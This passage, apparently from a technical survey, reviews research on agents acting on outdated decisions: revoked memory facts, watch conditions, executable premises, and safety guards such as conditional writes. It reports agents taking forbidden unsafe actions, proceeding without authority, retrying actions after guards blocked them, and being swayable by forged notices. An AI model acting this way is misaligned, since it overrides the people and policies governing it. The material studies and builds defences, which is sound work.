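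### Revoked facts that agents still act on

Even if the links are right and the system has marked the correct memory as no longer valid, the mark still has to affect what the agent reads. In September 2026, Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested this in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* on five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee). They loaded each with an old policy that permitted something harmful, such as letting one reviewer approve a software release, and a new policy that forbade it. An agent then queried its memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

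Revocation failed in three ways. Given the policy change as plain text, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee never recorded that the old policy had lapsed. Zep recorded the lapse in six of nine scenarios but did not pass that record to the application. Graphiti recorded it in four and made the record available, but its search ignored the record.

To measure the harm, Shen and colleagues wrote the mark into the store themselves. Graphiti returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same once they switched off its default filter, which hides expired facts. Across nine language models, agents using these two set-ups took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1 percent. The rate for individual models ranged from 15 to 60 percent and did not correspond to their general ability.

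When the search skipped marked records, no agent took the unsafe action in another 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2 percent, because the model received the text of both policies without the mark and could not tell which was superseded. In five of the nine scenarios, the agent's instructions explicitly forbade the unsafe action, but agents still took it in 12.9 percent of those trials.

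The researchers also built a guard for systems that expose no marks. It looks for facts that contradict each other and withholds the older one. An early version used search rank to guess which was older. In one set-up, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100 percent. When the later version cannot tell which fact is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

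A mark that retrieval ignores may help an auditor reconstruct what the system knew, but it does not protect the agent. Likewise, when a revision condition fires, writing "certificate lapsed" in a status field does not stop the payment if the agent's next search returns only "Ordered from A, because A is certified". Tether avoids this by changing the verdict that the agent reads. In a test that left the verdicts unchanged and showed the agent the records behind them instead, the share of failing objects it published rose from 0.3 to 2.6 percent.

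## A decision ledger that writes its own watch conditions

In the STALE and Tether tests, a user tells the agent about each change, even if only in passing. But news often comes from people who don't know about the agent's decision. In October 2026, Merimi and colleagues proposed a system that compares such news with every decision an agent has made but not yet carried out. When the language model makes a decision, it also writes revision conditions, which they call watch conditions. A search program later uses these to find relevant news.

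In the main example, a user asks an assistant at 13:05 for the best-rated restaurant within a 20-minute walk. The user wants to eat at 20:30 without a booking. The assistant picks Lovage Corner, rated 4.6 and in the Bellhaven district, over Red Bistro, rated 4.2 and in another district. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works at the Gorran substation, which will cut power from 19:50 until after midnight in every area the substation supplies. Bellhaven is one of those areas, so Lovage Corner will have to close.

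The notice doesn't mention the restaurant or the district, and neither the request nor the restaurant's description mentions a substation. The user can change plans until 19:00, so the assistant has 20 minutes to connect the notice to the restaurant.

### Six times and a limit on freshness

Merimi and colleagues use six times to describe a decision. The table shows these times for the restaurant and for the order of valves from supplier A.

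| Time | What happens | Restaurant | Valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_w | Someone writes the evidence | Before 13:05 | Before the 1st |
| t_v | The agent last verifies the evidence | By 13:05 | The 1st |
| t_d | The agent decides | 13:05 | The 1st |
| t_r | The chance to revise ends | 19:00 | The 7th |
| t_a | The decision takes effect | 20:30 | The 10th |
| t_e | The outcome is known | By about 22:30 | The 10th or later |

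When the decision takes effect, the age of the evidence is t_a − t_v, the sum of a freshness gap, t_d − t_v, and an execution gap, t_a − t_d. An agent that searches the web just before it decides can shrink the freshness gap to almost nothing, but the execution gap stays the same.

To work out how much this matters, suppose that a fact changes at a constant rate λ. In any short interval of length h, the chance of a change is then about λh, however long the fact has already stood. Divide a wait of length τ into n equal intervals. The fact survives each interval with probability 1 − λτ/n and all of them with probability (1 − λτ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λτ) as the intervals get shorter. Putting in the two gaps gives

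P(the fact still holds at t_a) = e^(−λ(t_d − t_v)) × e^(−λ(t_a − t_d)).

The first factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the agent verifies the fact when it decides. The probability is therefore at most e^(−λ(t_a − t_d)), the freshness ceiling.

For a fact that changes once every ten days on average, λ is 0.1 per day. If the agent acts two days after deciding, the ceiling is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. If its evidence was a day old when it decided, the probability would be e^(−0.3), or about 74 percent. Checking again just before deciding therefore adds about eight percentage points, and further checks that day can't add more. If the decision depends on three such facts that change independently, the exponents add and the ceiling drops to e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent.

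The same formula can help an agent decide what to watch. Over the nine days of the valve order, a certificate that changes once a year has a 98 percent chance of staying the same, while a price that changes once a week has a 28 percent chance. But most price changes would be too small to matter. The ceiling applies to a decision, rather than to a fact, only if a change in any one of the facts would mean the chosen option is no longer the best.

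The assumptions that facts change at a constant rate and independently of each other are also rough. Certificates expire on known dates, and one strike can disrupt several deliveries at once. If the three facts in the example always changed together, the ceiling would be 82 percent instead of 55 percent.

Only news that arrives between the decision and t_r can improve on the ceiling. Suppose the agent in the two-day example can revise its choice until 12 hours before it acts. A single fact has about a 5 percent chance of changing in those last 12 hours, and no revision condition can help with a change that late.

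### How a notice finds its decision

The decision ledger is a list of open decisions. Each entry contains the chosen option, the alternatives, the times, the evidence and a dossier of background facts. In practice the dossier would hold whatever the assistant looked up while deciding. In the restaurant example, it has 12 facts, including that the Gorran substation supplies Bellhaven and that locals call the district Chime Green. The others, such as where the district's tram line gets its power, are irrelevant to someone walking to dinner.

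The model reads the entry and writes three to eight watch conditions, each describing a specific event that would stop the user's activity. The model is instructed to name everything the activity depends on, including alternative names and anything further upstream, and to leave out whatever the user does not need. For example, "The Gorran substation loses power on Tuesday evening" would qualify, but a condition about the tram would not, because the user is walking.

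When a notice comes out, a search program compares its wording with the text and conditions of each open decision and forwards it to the three decisions that match best. This step doesn't use a language model. At the revision deadline, the model reads the entry and the forwarded notices, then either keeps its choice or switches. If a decision has received no notices, it stands without another model call.

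A watch condition therefore serves as a set of search terms. No program checks whether it has come true, whereas a program can run the executable premises of Lyu and colleagues as tests. If the valve agent wrote "B's price falls below $90", a notice saying that B now charges $95 would match it about as well as one saying that B charges $85. The model would have to compare the figures itself at the deadline.

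The agent would probably not write that condition, because the instructions, like a premortem, cover only ways the chosen option could fail. None of the notices in the tests concerns the rejected option either.

Waiting until the deadline can also waste time. If A's certificate lapses on the 4th, this agent won't reconsider until the 7th, three days after it could have ordered from B.

### The accuracy formula

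Merimi and colleagues split the accuracy of the final decisions, *A*, into the contributions of search and judgement:

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | Share of decisions that should change |
| K | Share of the decisions that should stand that the model keeps |
| ρ | Chance that decisive news reaches a decision that should change |
| S | Chance that the model switches when decisive news has reached it |
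| L | Chance that the model switches when decisive news has not reached it |

Take 100 valve orders, of which 20 should change, so π = 0.2. Decisive news reaches 15 of the 20, so ρ = 0.75. The agent switches on 14 of those 15 (S = 0.933) and, because of some other notice, on one of the remaining five (L = 0.2). It keeps 72 of the 80 orders that should stand (K = 0.9). Then

A = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.75 × 0.933 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87.

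An agent that ignored all news would get the 80 sound orders right and the other 20 wrong, for an accuracy of 80 percent. The ledger raises this by seven points. But if the agent using the ledger kept only 64 of the 80 sound orders, its accuracy would be 79 percent, slightly worse than ignoring the news. When few decisions need to change, a small loss in *K* can cancel a large gain in ρ.

The formula is true by arithmetic for any system, so experiments cannot confirm or refute it, but they can show how its terms behave, such as whether a model switches when it receives decisive news.

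### Three streams of fictional news

Merimi and colleagues used a program to generate the decisions and the news so that they would know the correct answer to every decision. All the names are fictional, so models cannot answer from memory. Each decision has two options, and the first is better unless a notice reveals that it will be unavailable at the time of the activity.

The researchers made three sets of decisions. DIRECT has 110 decisions, and its decisive notices name either the chosen option or something in its description, such as its district. STRESS has 75 decisions and adds more misleading notices, including closures of unrelated places with similar names. INDIRECT has 128 decisions about dinners, train journeys, hikes and shop pickups, and is the only set with cases like the substation example.

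Half of the INDIRECT decisions should change, and the other half should stand despite news that looks relevant. Among those that should change, the decisive notice mentions the chosen option in 16 cases, the dependency in the option's description in 16, that dependency under another name in 16, and only something upstream in 16. On average, 79 notices come out while a decision is open.

The tests compare several routers, or methods of choosing which notices each decision receives. The simplest forward nothing, everything, or only notices that contain the option's name. Others use BM25, a standard search method that scores each notice by the words it shares with a text, giving rare words more weight. The text is the decision alone, the decision with its whole dossier, or the decision with its watch conditions. A final router uses the answer key to forward exactly the related notices, including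 the misleading ones, so that any remaining errors come from the model's judgement.

### Results on the 128 indirect decisions

The second column of figures counts traps, which are notices about something that appears in the decision's dossier but doesn't affect the user's plans. There are 96 of them. The last three columns give the percentage of final decisions that were correct.

| Router | Decisive notices delivered (%) | Traps delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
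|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Option's name | 25 | 0 | 62.5 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Decision text | 62 | 17 | 78.9 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| Whole dossier | 100 | 89 | 93.0 | 61.7 | 54.7 |
| Watch conditions | 92 | 20 | 91.4 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| All notices | 100 | 96 | 91.4 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Related notices only | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | 70.3 | 59.4 |

Using the watch conditions delivered 59 of the 64 decisive notices and 20 traps, while using the whole dossier delivered all 64 notices but also 89 traps. In the restaurant example, the search program found the substation notice when it used the watch conditions, and all three models switched to Red Bistro. It missed the notice when it used only the decision text.

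The comparison of 20 traps with 89 overstates the advantage of watch conditions. The search program forwards each notice to three decisions, whether or not any of them depends on it. When the researchers forwarded each notice to only one decision, the whole dossier delivered 86 percent of decisive notices with 21 traps. Watch conditions delivered 92 percent with about the same number of traps, but needed three times as many deliveries. With one delivery per notice, watch conditions delivered only 72 percent.

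Accuracy across the three models was clearly higher with watch conditions than with the decision text. The models got 52 decisions right with watch conditions but wrong with the decision text, and the reverse happened on 23 (p = 0.001). The same comparison with the whole dossier was 26 to 16 in favour of watch conditions, which could be chance (p = 0.16). Only Ministral, the smallest model, showed a significant difference between the two, in favour of watch conditions. Claude did about equally well with either.

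Most of the failures involved upstream dependencies, which watch conditions should help with most. When the notice named only an upstream entity, the models made 75 percent of the necessary switches with watch conditions, 94 percent with the dossier and 35 percent with the decision text. The model that wrote the conditions seems to have left out some important links when it summarised the dossier.

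The matching method also matters. A search program that compared meanings instead of words delivered 84 percent of decisive notices using watch conditions, but it missed the substation notice. A general similarity measure may give too little weight to an unusual name like Gorran.

Watch conditions add little when the news names the option or a dependency in its description. On STRESS, matching notices to the decision text by shared words delivered every decisive notice, and accuracy was 97.3 percent for Claude, 98.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 85.3 percent for Qwen3-235B. With watch conditions, which the researchers tested on STRESS only with matching by meaning, accuracy was 93.3, 97.3 and 86.7 percent, respectively.

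A strong model can also do without a search program if there is little news. Claude did as well on INDIRECT when given all the notices as with watch conditions, though it used about three times as many input tokens as word matching. But there were only 79 short notices, and an agent with hundreds of open decisions could not read a day's real news for each of them.

### News about the wrong time

When the three models received a decisive notice about a decision, they switched in 91 to 100 percent of cases. They made most of their errors on decisions that should have stood. The table shows how many of these each model kept when it received all the related notices and no others. Each of the first four rows covers 16 decisions.

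| What the news describes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruption that starts after the activity | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| A disruption that ends before the activity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A harmless change | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| A disruption to something the user does not need | 100% | 62% | 25% |
| All 64 decisions | 100% | 41% | 19% |

Ministral and Qwen3-235B would abandon the restaurant planned for dinner at 20:30 because of a power cut in Bellhaven that ended at 17:00. The prompt gave them the time of the activity and told them to ignore changes that would not be in effect then. Merimi and colleagues conclude that these models react to the announcement of a change without checking when it applies.

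This explains much of the problem, since disruptions at the wrong time account for 27 of the 38 sound decisions that Qwen3-235B abandoned and 32 of the 52 that Ministral abandoned. But Ministral also abandoned half of its decisions when the news was harmless and three-quarters when the user did not need the affected facility. It may treat almost any news about its choice as a reason to abandon it. If so, better handling of dates would solve only part of the problem.

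Ordinary code can do some of the date checking. On STRESS, the researchers added a rule that drops a notice if the change it describes starts after the activity ends. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85.3 to 92.0 percent, but with only 75 decisions, the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In the valve example, a similar rule could discard a notice of a strike starting on the 15th, because A's delivery is due on the 10th.

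The high switching rates may not carry over to harder decisions. In these tests the agent has exactly one alternative, already described and known to be acceptable, so it only has to pick the other letter. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on geographic tasks while the world changes, shows a much larger gap between noticing events and deciding correctly. When the agents had observed every necessary event, they reported the events correctly in 76.7 percent of runs in one setting and 73.9 percent in the other, but reached a correct final decision in only 43.1 and 39.9 percent. The agents also searched mostly at the start of a task and did little targeted checking afterwards.

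Mistral 7B, an older model, could not reliably make even the simple choice. Merimi and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it often failed to give a valid answer. When it received only decisive notices, it switched in 49 percent of the decisions it answered.

### What the researchers supplied

In the INDIRECT test, Claude wrote the watch conditions for all three models so that each received the same news. This makes the comparison of their judgement fair, but the scores of Qwen3-235B and Ministral don't show that they could write useful conditions themselves.

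On DIRECT, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own watch conditions and reached 62.7 percent accuracy with them. It reached 71.8 percent when the search program compared each notice with the decision instead, though the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.076). The watch conditions used more tokens and found fewer of the decisive notices (78 percent against 84), including fewer of those that named only a dependency. DIRECT is an unfavourable test for watch conditions, however, because it has no upstream dependencies for them to name.

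The dossier helped Claude more. The decision itself doesn't mention the substation, but the generator included "The Bellhaven district is supplied with electricity by the Gorran substation" among the 12 background facts. Claude had to recognise which of those facts mattered to a diner, but didn't have to think of asking where the restaurant gets its power. An assistant choosing a restaurant in an ordinary city would have no reason to look that up. The 92 percent therefore measures how well conditions preserve dependencies the agent has already found, not coverage in the real world.

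The news was also more precise than real news. A program wrote the notices from templates that usually gave exact start and end times, whereas a newspaper might report that the dockers "could walk out as early as next week". The system doesn't check whether a notice is genuine. A model that switches more than 90 percent of the time on a decisive notice would presumably do so on a forged one, so a rival could draw customers away from Lovage Corner by announcing a false power cut there. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and asking the user to confirm important changes.

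### Why plans should resist reconsideration

Decades before language models, philosophers and AI researchers were debating how readily an agent should reopen a decision. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles a question. Someone who intends to be at a meeting at one o'clock stops weighing whether to go, starts working out how to get there, and can ignore invitations for the same hour. An agent with limited time to think needs intentions because it can't compare all its options at every moment, and the world changes while it tries.

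*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the idea into a design for artificial agents. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plan. A "filter override" runs alongside it and is a stored set of conditions under which the agent will consider a conflicting option anyway. After considering the option, the agent may still keep its plan.

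Watch conditions serve much the same purpose, except that the override responds to opportunities as well as problems. It can therefore include a condition such as "B's price falls below $90".

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in response to a conflicting option and bold when it does not. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace a faulty terminal's picture tube and brings a new tube.

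- On arrival, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering pays, because turning it up costs almost nothing.
- Alternatively, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but working this out takes so long that Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and move on.
- Or Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind and ignores it. This pays if the tube Rosie brought is better, or if the spare is slightly better but comparing them would have held up important work.

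No override can get every such case right. An override that fired only when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change would already contain the answer, so the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. Making an override more sensitive catches more chances to improve a decision but also causes more wasted deliberation, which is the usual trade-off between coverage and false alarms.

The override also has to take much less computation than the deliberation it is meant to save. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation. Comparing B's price with $90 or matching the words of a notice meets this standard, but calculating the full value of every alternative does not.

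### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation to test such policies and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear while it works, at a rate the experimenter controls. A robot heading for one hole has to decide whether to think again when another appears.

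*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare time-based policies. The cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, the bold agent only after finishing its current plan, and others after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

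Later experiments had more complicated results. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* tested 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials per combination. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) also varied how long planning took. The studies measured rates of change differently, so the numbers in the table can be compared only within a row.

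| Study | Slow change | Faster change | Very fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinny and Georgeff | Bold better | Not given in the summary | Cautious better |
| Pollack | No clear difference at rate 1 | Most committed agent better at rates 3 to 50 | No clear difference at rate 60 |
| Schut and Wooldridge, planning takes no time | Bold better | Cautious better from about rate 28 | Cautious better |

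Pollack attributes the rise and fall in the value of commitment to two opposing effects. When the world changes slowly, few new options come up, so an agent saves little by ignoring them. As change speeds up, the agent has more options to ignore and less time to think, so commitment helps more. At still higher rates, the agent completes so few tasks that each missed opportunity matters more, and the advantage of commitment shrinks again.

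The time planning takes probably explains much of the disagreement over fast-changing worlds. Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent, which replanned before every step, lost nothing by doing so when planning took no time, but its performance suffered more than the other agents' when planning took four steps. Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that estimated before each step whether deliberating was worthwhile. When planning took no time, this agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves.

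The experimenters told the adaptive agent how fast new holes appeared, but an agent that buys valves would have to estimate how often prices and delivery dates change. The adaptive agent compared the distance to its current hole with the average distance to any point divided by the number of expected new holes. Cariani also doubts that these two quantities are good measures of what deliberation is worth. He argues that an agent should respond to what has changed, not just to the passage of time. The ledger fits this advice because it leaves a decision alone unless a notice matches it, however many days pass.

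### When thinking again makes things worse

Language-model agents face the same choice each time they could revise a plan. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) varied how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a new plan while playing Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and while searching for a target in a partly hidden network. In both environments, an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning.

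They distinguish three drawbacks of planning: the tokens it uses, the delay it adds and the instability that comes from changing course too often. They model the instability as k × f × (1 − Q), where *f* is the frequency of replanning, *Q* is the average quality of the plans and *k* is a constant. Frequent replanning therefore adds little instability if the plans are good. The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model to decide when to plan, first on 1,024 example games and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress in the game and could penalize the length of plans. The model learned to follow a plan and replace it only when necessary.

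*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite on BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid world. The agent succeeded more often and finished in fewer steps when it updated its plan at every step than when it did so every two or five steps. But it had been trained with an update at every step, so the less frequent schedules may have done worse partly because they were unfamiliar.

Bratman's framework assumes that an agent's deliberation works properly, so an agent that reconsiders a sound plan wastes time but keeps the plan. The INDIRECT results show that weak language models do not meet that assumption. When Ministral received only related notices, it made every necessary switch but kept only 19 percent of its sound decisions. Half the decisions in that test needed to change, so it scored 59 percent, compared with 50 percent if it had ignored the notices. If one decision in five needed to change, the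 same rates would give it 0.8 × 0.188 + 0.2 × 1, or 35 percent, while ignoring the notices would give it 80 percent.

By the same calculation, Ministral benefits from reconsidering only if more than about 45 percent of its decisions need to change, and Qwen3-235B only if more than about 37 percent do. The thresholds are probably lower in everyday use, because every sound decision in the test received misleading news, and many real ones would receive none. Claude kept all its sound decisions when it received only related notices, so reconsidering them only used extra tokens.

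## Rechecking a pending refund against executable premises

If a revision condition is written as code, a program can check whether it still holds without relying on how a language model reacts to news. Lyu and colleagues built a prototype called ATR that holds back an agent's proposed action until a program has rechecked the conditions that justify it.

Their example is an agent that handles refunds. It reads that an £80 order has arrived, that the order is defective, and that nobody has refunded it yet. It also reads that it may refund up to £100. The agent proposes an £80 refund and waits for approval. Five premises, or conditions that have to stay true, justify the refund:

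1. The order has arrived.
2. It has a defect.
3. Nobody has issued a refund for it.
4. £80 is no more than the current refund limit.
5. The agent has authority to issue refunds.

The table shows five things that could happen before the payment.

| Change | Effect on the premises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh: update the name and proceed |
| The limit falls to £90 | Premise 4 still holds | Keep: proceed as planned |
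| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | Premise 2 fails | Replan: drop this refund and reconsider the task |
| The limit falls to £50 | Premise 4 fails | Block: do not pay |
| Another worker issues the refund | Premise 3 fails | Block: do not pay |

Databases commonly give a record a new version number whenever it changes. All five changes therefore cause what Lyu and colleagues call a version conflict, in which a record no longer has the version the agent read. Only the last three cause a decision conflict, in which a premise has become false or impossible to verify. A system that started again after every version conflict would discard the refund twice unnecessarily.

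Developers decide in advance whether the failure of each premise leads to replanning or blocking. If several premises fail, the more severe response applies. ATR also blocks an action if it cannot verify a premise about safety or authority.

### From a changed fact to the affected decision

ATR keeps four kinds of linked records. A read is a fact the agent saw, with its version number. A decision is a conclusion, here that the customer is eligible, with its premises. An intent is the proposed refund, and an effect is the attempt to pay it.

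A reverse index lists the decisions that used each fact. When the refund limit changes, ATR looks up the limit, finds the eligibility decision and follows the links forward to the pending refund. If the index is detailed enough, ATR reruns only premise 4. Unlike the links in Tether, a premise also records which changes matter, so the refund stands if the limit falls to £90.

Notices of changes can arrive late or not at all, so ATR also rereads the required facts just before the payment and compares their versions. This step is necessary even when a person has approved the refund. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an approval may be correct when given but wrong by the time the agent acts, because other actions have used up the budget.

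Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that two common tools for building agents, LangChain's approval step and the OpenHands toolkit, do not reread the approval or outside facts when an approved action runs. Language models did not reliably check these things themselves. In one test, all five models mostly went ahead without authority when nobody told them it had changed, even in many cases where they could have looked it up.

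### The gap between checking and paying

Suppose ATR finds all five premises true, and then another worker refunds the order before the agent's payment goes through. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in language-model agents.

Lyu and colleagues close the gap with a conditional write. ATR sends the payment with an instruction to apply it only if the order's version hasn't changed since ATR checked it. The other worker's refund has changed the version, so the database rejects the payment and ATR rechecks the premises. In each of 7,000 tests, two programs tried to update the same record at once, and exactly one succeeded.

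A conditional write protects only the records whose versions it checks. The refund limit is in a separate policy record, so lowering it does not change the order's version. In 100 staged trials, the limit was lowered between ATR's check and the payment. Every payment went through when the database checked only the order's version, and none did when it also checked the policy's.

If the two records belong to different systems, a single write may not be able to check both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the approval service issues a permit for exactly one action and the system that carries out the action uses up the permit in the same step. The permit expires after a set time, but withdrawing the approval does not cancel a permit already issued.

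### What the safety guarantee assumes

Lyu and colleagues state a safety proposition, which they support with a sketch of a proof. ATR cannot let an action through while a blocking premise is false, provided that the conditional write covers the facts behind that premise and five assumptions hold:

1. The record links every fact that could affect the action to that action.
2. The code for each premise tests it correctly.
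3. Any change that could affect a premise also changes the version number, or other marker, that ATR compares.
4. The version number sent with the write comes from the same reading of the facts that the program checked.
5. The target system applies the write only if all these version numbers still match.

The third assumption can fail even for an ordinary document like supplier A's certificate. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that stores a copy of a supplier's certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate, the stored copy stays the same, so a program that compares files finds no change. To detect the revocation, the agent has to check the issuer's register.

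The fourth can fail if the language model supplies the version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small models on a PostgreSQL database. The models sometimes wrote a version number other than the one they had seen, and the wrong number could happen to match the record's new version. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9 percent of decisions, but none got through when the surrounding software kept the number.

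The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the customer has already recovered the £80 through their bank. All five premises are true, but the refund would pay the customer twice. ATR can link a decision to all of its inputs when it is unclear which ones the decision depends on. That would not help here, because the agent never read the bank's records and nobody wrote a premise about them.

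### Fifteen cases, run 210,000 times

Lyu and colleagues tested ATR on refunds, repairs to cloud services and purchasing. Each scenario had five changes, and the researchers ran the resulting 15 cases a total of 210,000 times. ATR gave the expected outcome every time, without releasing an invalid action or stopping a valid one. With no check, 126,000 invalid actions went through. A system that replanned after every version conflict released none of these but also discarded all 84,000 valid actions.

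The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules. Developers wrote the premises, and the same business rules determined the correct answers. No language model took part, so the experiment provides no evidence that an agent could write such premises. The repetitions add little evidence, because a program with fixed rules should always give the same answer to the same case.

In a smaller test with ten cases, ATR saved its work, shut down and restarted before checking. It evaluated an average of 0.6 premises per change, compared with 6.0 for a program that rechecked everything. With 4,093 recorded reads, a check took 9.3 microseconds, while the full scan took about 2.6 milliseconds. Even the full scan takes negligible time compared with a call to a language model. The difference would matter more if checking each premise required a slow request to another company's system, but these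 timings don't include such requests.

The researchers also deleted the only link between a critical fact and the action in a random share of unsafe cases. When they deleted 1, 5 and 10 percent of these links, ATR released 0.95, 5.05 and 9.97 percent of the unsafe actions, so nearly every missing link led to an unsafe release. The experiment does not measure how often an agent would leave out a link in practice.

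Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting access. All three guards in the table stopped every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. The last column counts five further dangers that the conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expires before the agent grants access.

| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unlisted dangers caught |
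|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tracked data | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| The version of the record | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| The written conditions | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The 80 percent depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose. But the pattern probably holds more widely, since a crude check reacts to changes that nobody thought to list. When an action is irreversible and harmless changes are rare, a developer could reasonably accept the false alarms and use the version check as well.

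Adding a missing condition does not always repair the guard. One unlisted danger was that a new job might start using a file just before the agent deleted it. Zheng and colleagues added a condition that no job was using the file, but the deletion still went through in all 100 trials in which it overlapped with a job starting to use the file. These deletions stopped only when both operations had to lock the file's record first.

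### Code and prose compared

Code is well suited to comparing recorded values, including several at once. In the valve order, two small price changes together made B cheaper than A without meeting any of the agent's separate conditions. A premise that requires A's total cost to be no higher than B's would catch this.

Prose can describe events that no database field contains, as in the catch-all condition that something prevents A from delivering by the 10th.

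A program can run code after every change and get the same answer from the same data. But a manager who understands refunds may be unable to tell from the code whether it tests the right thing. The manager can easily judge a condition written as a sentence, but a person or model has to interpret it each time. In the tests of prose watch conditions, small language models often abandoned sound decisions over harmless news.

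Executable premises can also break when the shop changes how it stores data. If it starts recording refunds in a new field, a premise that checks "nobody has refunded this order" by reading the old field will stay true even after a refund. If it starts storing amounts in pence, the £80 order becomes 8,000, which is over the limit of 100, and refunds stop. A person reading the premises in plain English would cope with both changes, but two people might disagree about whether "the customer's situation has changed."

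An agent can record both code that stops the action and a sentence that explains why. Zheng and colleagues found that explanations made four small models less likely to retry an unsafe action after a guard blocked it. The models tried again in 48.2 percent of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. Giving them the current data reduced this to 26.6 percent, and also telling them which condition had failed reduced it to 1.6 percent.

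### When a model writes the code

In 2026, several groups had language models write executable conditions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn a company's written policy into rules that block an agent's actions. The model translated an instruction to authenticate users first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. Automatic checks found that 36.7 percent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13.2 percent for a retailer could not work as written, and repaired or rejected them. With the remaining rules in force, the share of data-changing actions that violated policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retail agent.

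In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) asked models what each of 100 invented software tools requires and produces. The best model identified the requirements almost perfectly, though it chose from a fixed vocabulary. Its full descriptions, which also included effects and risk level, matched the reference for 77 percent of the tools.

Both projects produce standing rules for a policy or a tool. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) comes closer to revision conditions. Its agents write a program that carries out a task without them. For each rule in the program, the agent states what the rule relies on and writes code to check this at every step. The researchers then change the environment and see whether the checks raise an alarm when the program fails, defined as losing more than half of its performance.

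The table gives results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The third column covers changes that the program coped with, where an alarm was unnecessary.

| Task | Failures without an alarm | Alarms after changes the program coped with |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, a submarine game | 52% of 168 | 23% |
| Kangaroo, a climbing game | 55% of 22 | 8% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 64% of 25 | 13% |
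| AppWorld, compiling a daily report from several apps | 89% of 28 | 0% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0 of 8 | 32% |

The checks often tested something true but irrelevant. In Seaquest, the submarine has to rescue divers, and one program checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The check could pass or fail only when the submarine touched a diver, which never happened again, so it raised no alarm as rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by checking that every message from A confirms delivery by the 10th, because that condition would never fail if A stopped sending messages.

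The original instructions for the games did not mention that a failed check would bring the agent back to repair the program. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would do this. In Seaquest, the share of failures that new Codex programs missed then fell from 69 to 6 percent. In AppWorld, where the original instructions already mentioned alarms, it fell from 95 percent to zero. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100 percent of failures in AppWorld.

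In Seaquest, Codex added a check that rescues kept happening within a time limit, but it did not get better at listing what its rules relied on. Without such checks, the new programs would have missed 70 percent of failures. This kind of check suits a task that produces results continually, but it cannot protect a single refund because the result comes only after the money has gone. The AppWorld solution is more useful for refunds. Codex compared independent ways of getting the same information, much as a refund agent could compare the order record with the bank's.

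Asking for broader coverage did not work. The researchers told Codex to write a monitor that recorded every kind of object in Seaquest and the range of every number. The monitor missed no failures, but it raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of games where nothing had changed.

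## Decision records that must name what would reverse them

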